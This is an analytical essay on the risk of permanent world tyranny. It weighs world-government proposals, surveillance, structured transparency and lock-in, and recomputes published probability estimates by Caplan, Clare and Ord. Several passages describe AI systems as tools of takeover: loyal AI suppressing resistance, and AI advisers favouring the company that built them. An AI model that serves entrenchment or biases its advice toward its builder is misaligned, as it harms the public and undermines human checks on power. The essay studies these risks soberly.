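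One-sided recognition is unstable. People who are denied it keep fighting for it, and suppressing them takes a lot of resources. The powerful are not satisfied either, because respect from someone they consider inferior means little to them. States therefore gradually accept one another's right to exist, fight more limited wars and begin to protect each other from aggressors. But a state can still abandon this arrangement, so nobody's recognition is secure until a world state enforces it. Wendt guesses that a world state will take about 200 years to form.

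If Wendt is right, a world state could last only if it recognised all its members, so a permanent world tyranny would be impossible. But his argument depends on oppressed people continuing to resist and on their resistance being hard to suppress. Rulers with loyal AI systems could suppress it easily, and subjects designed to approve of their ruler would not resist. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), the political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected more generally that Wendt relies on people's choices to bring about the world state but neglects those choices by calling the result inevitable.

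Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper for Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, that global institutions would make extinction less likely. The systems they consider range from a world state to a union of countries so closely connected that war between them becomes virtually impossible. They say any such system would settle disputes and make cooperation much easier.

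Wars between great powers are the most likely to involve enough nuclear or biological weapons to threaten everyone. Even in peacetime, rivalry leads states to take risks they would otherwise avoid. During the Cold War the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme, which accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Distrust can also make protective technology dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a system for deflecting asteroids might increase the danger if countries could not trust each other to use it properly.

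The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that global unity would help so much. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have roughly twenty times as strong an incentive to prevent extinction as one that cared only about Americans. He thinks that is too little to reassure somebody who believes the risk is high. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit comes from removing war and arms races, whatever the government's incentives. This is a good reply because two governments that both want to survive may still end up in an arms race.

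But Jebari and Adler's paper considers only extinction, so it leaves out the possibility that the system becomes a tyranny. It also treats a world state and a European-style union as roughly equivalent, because both would reduce the danger of war. They are very different as defences against tyranny, since countries in a union could keep their own armies and courts. Jebari and Adler also want the system to last, because extinction risk would rise again when it fell apart, but its stability would also help anyone who captured the system to keep it.

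### Working out the trade-off

Suppose that without a world authority there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of permanent tyranny. The authority would cut the chance of extinction to 4% but raise the chance of tyranny to 5%. If E is the loss from extinction and T is the loss from tyranny, the authority is worthwhile only if

6% × E > 4% × T

This is true only if tyranny is less than 1.5 times as bad as extinction. The total chance of catastrophe falls from 11% to 9%, but the two catastrophes may not be equally bad. The table uses the losses from the earlier comparison of extinction and tyranny.

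| Kind of tyranny | Loss from extinction | Loss from tyranny | Expected loss without the authority | Expected loss with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Cruel | 100 | 150 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Cruel, if the future is expected to reach only a tenth of its potential | 10 | 60 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The authority is clearly worthwhile if the tyranny would be mild, and makes no difference if the tyranny would be cruel. If the future is likely to fall far short of its potential anyway, extinction would destroy less value, and the authority does more harm than good.

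The result also depends on how long the risks continue. If the same chances applied every century, humanity would eventually suffer either extinction or tyranny. The authority would mainly replace extinction with tyranny, cutting the share of histories that end in extinction from about 91% to 44% and raising the share that end in tyranny from 9% to 56%. It would also delay the end by about two centuries on average. Apart from the value of that delay, the authority would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less bad than extinction, so the threshold would fall from 1.5 to about 1. The case for an authority is therefore stronger if it is needed only for a dangerous period and can then safely disappear.

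Much of the devastation Bostrom has in mind would not be permanent. He defines it as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold below extinction because people might reasonably accept more surveillance to prevent even a disaster of that size. If only one such disaster in fifty led to extinction or permanent collapse, cutting the chance of devastation from 10% to 4% would reduce existential risk by only 0.12 percentage points. A larger rise than that in the chance of an equally bad permanent tyranny would outweigh the long-term benefit, although the authority might still save more than a billion lives.

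The risk of tyranny without an authority may also be higher than 1%. Bostrom argues that people who build a system calmly and with good intentions might prevent frightened people from building a worse one during a crisis. If the chance of tyranny without the authority were already 4%, the authority would raise it by only one percentage point. The authority would then be worthwhile unless tyranny were at least six times as bad as extinction. Nobody has reliable estimates of these chances, and small changes in them can reverse the conclusion.

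### How fear of extinction can justify drastic powers

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that studying existential risk can itself increase the danger. If researchers persuade a government that humanity may die out, almost any measure might seem justified. They call the harm a response can do "response risk". They are particularly worried about the view that preventing extinction protects an astronomically valuable future, because a ruler could use that view to override the interests of people alive today.

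Governments have often used danger to gain power. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nuclear weapons led to much more official secrecy and gave the president sole power to order an attack that could kill tens of millions. Cremer and Kemp say governments tend to assert their authority in a crisis, which they call the "Stomp Reflex". They also cite a study which found that natural disasters killed more people where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. The emergency powers may not have caused the extra deaths, because badly run governments may be both quicker to use such powers and worse at rescuing people.

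Cremer and Kemp describe universal surveillance as Bostrom's preferred solution, which is unfair because he reaches no overall judgement. But they have reason to worry about how others will use his work. In the policy implications listed at the start of his paper, Bostrom says that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need constant worldwide surveillance. A politician could quote that line and leave out his warnings. Cremer and Kemp also point out that armed forces, powerful states and large technology companies create many of the most dangerous technologies and would probably run the surveillance, so the system might exempt the people most able to cause a catastrophe.

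They would rather ban or delay dangerous technologies and let assemblies of ordinary citizens judge which risks to take. They cite a 1976 treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research on it. This shows that states can sometimes give up a line of military research. But a ban on something that one person can make at home needs enforcement in every home, so it may lead back to surveillance. Bans work best on technologies that still need large laboratories or rare materials.

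The remedy could also create more people who want to destroy civilisation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of such people (the "apocalyptic residual"). His example is from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist whose father is beaten to death during China's Cultural Revolution later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible, but a novel is very weak evidence for it. The effect should also be small by Bostrom's arithmetic, because if halving the number of would-be destroyers reduces the danger by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should increase the danger by a similar amount.

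Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people could identify those that would destroy civilization and avoid developing them. They might then need to monitor only a few kinds of research instead of everybody's lives. But a detailed map would help terrorists find the dangerous technologies, so its makers might have to keep part of it secret.

### Can limits make an authority safe?

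An authority created to prevent extinction could have a narrow mandate. Bostrom says the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the power to stop acts that almost everybody strongly opposes, and to settle international disputes that could devastate civilisation. The authority would not need to control taxes, religion or trade. But cameras that can detect someone building a bomb can also detect someone printing a banned newspaper, so the equipment could be used beyond the mandate. Somin's Cato Institute essay notes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time despite their federal constitutions, often during crises.

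Giving the authority tools that are useless for most other purposes seems safer than relying on its promises. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. Officials could use the companies' records to find someone ordering parts of a deadly virus, but would learn almost nothing from them about political opponents. Bostrom regards such measures as only partial protection because they would leave other dangers uncovered.

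Another possibility is to divide control. Deudney wants states to require several separate authorities to agree before anyone can use their nuclear weapons. According to Jebari and Adler, he thinks this would restrain states without giving all the weapons to one world government. Bostrom describes a similar idea for surveillance, called structured transparency. Several independent bodies would have to give permission for the system to operate, and officials would receive only the information they needed.

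Suppose five bodies control a surveillance system, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 5% chance of failing to answer a legitimate request in time.

| Approvals needed | Chance that corrupt bodies can approve abuse alone | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring approval from three of the five bodies works well on both counts only if the bodies fail independently. A terrorist attack could frighten all five at once, and one political movement could win control of them all. The bodies would be more independent if they were in different countries and had different sources of money and staff.

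The case for creating an authority is strongest when the danger is temporary, and an expiry date could make the authority temporary too. But governments often extend emergency powers. Roman dictators originally served for at most six months, yet Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BCE and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BCE. The US Congress set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. A few that it had kept temporary expired in 2020. An expiry date therefore offers some protection, provided that the authority cannot control the people who vote on renewal. But if the technology were still dangerous when the authority expired, the original problem would return.

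A right to leave conflicts most directly with the authority's purpose. If a country could leave, people who wanted to build forbidden weapons could go there. The authority could let people move freely between regions with different taxes, schools and laws, and Somin accepts that a world government might make this easier by removing barriers to migration. But people could not escape the authority itself by moving. A right to leave might work for an organisation meant mainly to prevent wars, because the remaining members could still defend one another. It would be much harder to allow if a single unmonitored laboratory could kill billions.

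### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill faces a similar problem when he tries to keep the future open. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good society would be. He thought it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as making society's values permanent or settling other stars.

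A long reflection would need protection, because a country that cared only about power could conquer the others while they were thinking. MacAskill therefore accepts that people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more complete lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox. Passages from his book, quoted by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, give examples such as certain forms of free speech, which would help better ideas spread, and international rules that might stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

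Hanson replies that central powers strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to limit competition between countries, could themselves take over and lock in everyone's values. He thinks MacAskill overlooks this danger. Competition might eventually make values converge too, but Hanson expects them to converge much faster if central organisations regulate competition. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much, so he expects less benefit from centuries of debate.

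His objection is strongest against a limit on population. Somebody would have to enforce the limit on the most populous country, which might also be one of the most powerful, and an organisation that could do this could probably enforce much else too. Free speech is different because each country can protect it through its own courts and newspapers. A treaty could encourage countries to do so without creating a world police force, and if one country broke the treaty, people elsewhere could still speak freely.

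But leaving everything to competition is dangerous too. MacAskill argues that without any intervention, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress the others. Hanson's warning therefore supports weak enforcement spread among many countries more than it supports having no common rules. Weak, dispersed enforcement could protect much debate and variety, but it might not stop a determined superpower or a lone terrorist with a black-ball technology.

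## How likely is it?

Published estimates range from well below 1% over the next century to 5% over the next thousand years. They refer to different outcomes and periods, so some are closer than they look. All are personal judgements, since there are no past cases of permanent world rule to count. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* calls attempts to quantify such risks speculative.

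### What each estimate measures

The best-known estimate comes from Caplan's 2008 chapter, which gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. Such a government could still fall later, so part of the 5% covers what Bostrom would call an endurable disaster. 80,000 Hours also quotes Caplan's estimates for particular circumstances.

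| Circumstances over the next thousand years | Caplan's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| No assumption | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan presumably thought that a government in charge of genetic screening could select for obedience, while free parents mostly would not. But the number of countries makes by far the largest difference. His figures also imply that he gave unification at most a 20% chance. With a 25% risk of lasting tyranny under unification, any higher chance would by itself put his total above 5%.

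The total did not frighten him. He wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of stable totalitarianism, estimated the risk over roughly the next century at about 0.3%, which the profile summarises as below 1%. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*, he gave his own estimate as "much less than 1%".

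Ord's 2020 table of risks has no separate figure for dystopia. Michael Aird explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) that Ord grouped it with nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord gave the whole group about a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He said each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of roughly 0.7% to 6%. Permanent rule by one power accounts for only part of this, because the group includes other risks and some dystopias have no ruler.

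Ord's other categories may include some of the risk of tyranny. He put unforeseen man-made risks at about 1 in 30 and "unaligned artificial intelligence" at about 1 in 10. Aird could not tell whether the AI figure includes systems that faithfully obey a power-hungry person. If it does, Ord may have thought tyranny much more likely than the 1 in 50 suggests.

Aird also compiled a database of existential risk estimates made up to May 2020. It includes a 2008 conference survey in which the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%. That figure does not cover tyranny, which humanity could survive. Aird warned that the estimates in the database are unlikely to be independent, since many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's.

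MacAskill judges that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, but this isn't a probability of tyranny either. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. The expected variance would fall by a third if there were a one-in-three chance of this century settling the outcome for good. A settled future would be equally likely to be good or bad, so the chance of being stuck with the bad one would be one in six. The variance would also fall by about a third if nothing were settled and events only moved the chance of the good future from 50% to either 79% or 21%.

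More recent work does not always give a number. The 2025 profile of extreme power concentration from 80,000 Hours considers a broader outcome, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. It calls the probability "high enough to be very concerning" but gives no figure. The surveys and forecasts it cites are about developments that could contribute to this outcome. For example, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, but many countries could field such weapons without any of them ruling the world.

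### Clare's calculation, step by step

80,000 Hours multiplies three probabilities:

- Future technology, particularly AI, makes permanent entrenchment possible: 25%.
- A leader or group tries to use it for that purpose: 25%.
- They gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and entrench their rule: 5%.

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.3125%, or 1 in 320. 80,000 Hours rounds this to 0.3%, or about 1 in 330, and says it is very uncertain about all three.

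Clare's 25% chance that permanent entrenchment becomes possible looks low to anyone who expects AGI soon. MacAskill's Forethought essay of August 2025 cites Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. If entrenchment requires AGI, and AGI has a 90% chance of arriving, Clare's figure implies only about a 28% chance that AGI would make entrenchment possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider entrenchment more feasible than that, so someone who accepts their argument might put the chance that it becomes possible at 50% or more. But they allow that the techniques could take time to develop, and Clare's estimate covers only about a century.

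The 25% for an attempt also seems low. Several Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality, some of which probably contained poisons such as lead. Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nazarbayev spent millions of dollars of Kazakhstan's money on extending life, which reportedly produced little except a yogurt drink called Nar. Rulers who want to live longer often also want to rule for ever, though the two desires are distinct.

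The more leaders who could try to entrench their rule, the more likely it is that at least one will. If twenty leaders had access to the technology during the century and each had a 5% chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 64%. But many of those leaders would run weak countries, so their attempts would be less likely to succeed. An estimate that counts more leaders should therefore use a lower average chance of success.

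The 5% chance of success covers both defeating the competition and making the victory permanent. If the two were equally difficult, each would have about a 22% chance, which sounds much less pessimistic. MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion would probably leave one country or alliance far stronger than all others. If he is right, most of the difficulty in this step is in making the rule permanent.

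The calculation also does not include the probability that the regime would be bad. A group might entrench its rule and govern well. If 80% of successful attempts led to tyranny, the risk would fall to 0.25%.

### How far the result moves

The three probabilities are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the overall estimate, and doubling all three makes it eight times as large.

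Correlation between the steps also matters. Suppose that if entrenchment becomes possible, there is an even chance that a few people control the best AI. In that case there is a 45% chance of an attempt and a 9% chance that it succeeds. If AI is widely shared instead, the chances are 5% and 1%. The averages are still 25% and 5%, but most attempts now happen where they are most likely to work. The overall risk is

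25% × (45% × 9% + 5% × 1%) / 2 ≈ 0.51%

Attempts and success could also be negatively correlated, since concentrated AI might tempt more leaders to try while making everyone else more watchful. If the chance of success were 1% where AI was concentrated and 9% where it was shared, the risk would fall to about 0.11%.

| Version of the calculation | Overall risk |
| --- | --- |
| As published | 0.31% |
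| One step doubled | 0.63% |
| All three steps doubled | 2.5% |
| All three steps halved | 0.04% |
| Attempts concentrated where success is likely | 0.51% |
| Attempts concentrated where success is unlikely | 0.11% |

Clare's 5% should already allow for such correlations, because he describes it as the chance of success given that entrenchment is possible and somebody tries. In the example where a few people control AI, the correct figure for this step would be 8.2%. But someone estimating this figure could easily picture an average dictator instead of the kind who would try.

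### Many steps and vivid stories

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a takeover can make the risk look too small. If there are ten steps and each is given a 70% chance, the overall chance is under 3%. But a ruler who had completed the first five would probably have an army, money and loyal officials, and would find the rest easier. If the last five steps each had a 95% chance, the overall chance would be 13%.

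Clare's figure of 0.31% covers only one route to permanent rule, so it shouldn't be treated as the whole risk. It is for a case where one power gains a decisive advantage over its rivals, which best fits a government that becomes strong enough to dominate the world. 80,000 Hours also lists international institutions that gradually become totalitarian, the use of AI to overthrow a democracy, and permanent totalitarian rule over one large country. If each of these three were also 0.31% likely, the total for all four routes would be about 1.2%, or about 0.9% without the single-country case. The routes are not independent, since most or all of them need advanced AI, but with probabilities this small the overlap barely changes the total.

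Vivid stories tend to cause the opposite error. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland, which made the suspension easier to imagine. That higher probability cannot be right, because a suspension with an invasion is only one of the ways a suspension could happen.

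As an illustration, 80,000 Hours tells a story about a company called Apex that runs from a breakthrough in 2029 to control of the American economy in 2035, and includes details such as a blocked veto of a merger. Each detail makes the story easier to believe but less likely to come true. If the story needed six developments, each with an even chance given the ones before, its probability would be 1.6%. That wouldn't mean the total risk is low, because events could lead to the same result in many other ways.

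### Why the estimates differ

Much of the apparent gap between Caplan's and Clare's estimates comes from the time horizon. If Caplan's 5% were spread evenly over ten centuries, it would be about 0.5% per century, compared with Clare's 0.3%. The estimates are therefore quite close, although they were made about seventeen years apart, with AI advancing in between, and Clare had a much longer-lasting regime in mind.

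There is little reason to expect the risk to be spread evenly over time. Clare's figure includes a 75% chance that entrenchment will not be possible this century. Once technology made it possible, the other two probabilities in his estimate would give a risk of 1.25% per century, or about 12% over a thousand years. The risk might instead peak soon after the technology arrived and then fall, if people learned to prevent its misuse or established a good order that lasted.

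The estimates also differ in how bad and how lasting the regime must be. Caplan's covers regimes that last at least a thousand years, Clare's covers rule that could continue indefinitely, and Ord's covers only existential catastrophes. 80,000 Hours suggests that permanent tyranny in one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Someone who counts that case should give a higher probability than someone who requires a world government, though tyranny in one country would probably do less damage than tyranny over the whole world.

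Different expectations about AI explain another part of the disagreement. MacAskill thinks that advanced AI will more likely than not lead to explosive technological progress. In a survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave only a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence. Such forecasts are unstable, however. In the same survey, the forecast was an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of all jobs being fully automated only by 2116. If progress is slow, rivals will have more time to catch up and governments will have more time to respond.

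Expected resistance may be the hardest input to judge, because it depends partly on how seriously people take the estimate. 80,000 Hours puts a would-be ruler's chance of success at only 5%, partly because it expects the rest of the world to fight back. Suppose there is an 80% chance of strong resistance, which leaves the ruler a 2% chance of success, and a 20% chance of weak resistance, which leaves a 17% chance. The average is 5%. If everyone relaxed because the overall risk was only 0.3%, resistance would be weak and the risk would rise to about 1.1%, so a low estimate that assumes resistance is a poor reason to relax.

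Most powerful people would lose from somebody else's takeover and so have good reason to oppose it. The newer 80,000 Hours profile raises the concern that they might not anticipate it, especially if AI progress is very fast or the AI systems advising them favour the company that built them. Caplan's estimate predates this concern, and Clare's does not treat it as a separate step.

### What does the spread of autocracy add?

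Autocracy has been spreading. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates countries on the quality of their elections, courts and civil liberties. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Some countries are close to the dividing line, so the number of autocracies could be from 84 to 105. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Democracy is declining in 44 countries and improving in 18.

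The population figures depend heavily on a few large countries. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of the drop.

These numbers are only weak evidence about permanent world rule. Of the 92 autocracies, 57 still hold multiparty elections, though not free and fair ones, and few of the rest are totalitarian. The 92 are also separate states with rival rulers, and many of them would fight to avoid being absorbed into a world government run by another.

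Nord and colleagues report that there were only 36 democracies fifty years ago, far fewer than today. No autocracy came close to ruling the world then. The number later rose to 95 before it began to fall. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, has observed that the current decline is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually involves less violence and less consolidated power.

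In Clare's calculation, more autocracies would mainly raise the chance that somebody tries to entrench their rule. If that chance rose from 25% to 30%, the total probability would rise from 0.31% to 0.38%. The spread of autocracy could matter more if it reduced resistance. Nord and colleagues find that democracy, weighted by the size of countries' economies, is at its lowest level in over fifty years. This suggests that democracies now have a smaller share of the resources needed to oppose a would-be world ruler.

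Political conditions in the countries that lead in AI are more relevant than the worldwide count of autocracies. China is a closed autocracy, in which citizens cannot choose their national leaders in multiparty elections. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over fifty years, although they find its elections largely unaffected so far. By their measure, Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a century. Weaker checks in a leading AI state would make a takeover from within easier, even if the number of autocracies stopped rising.
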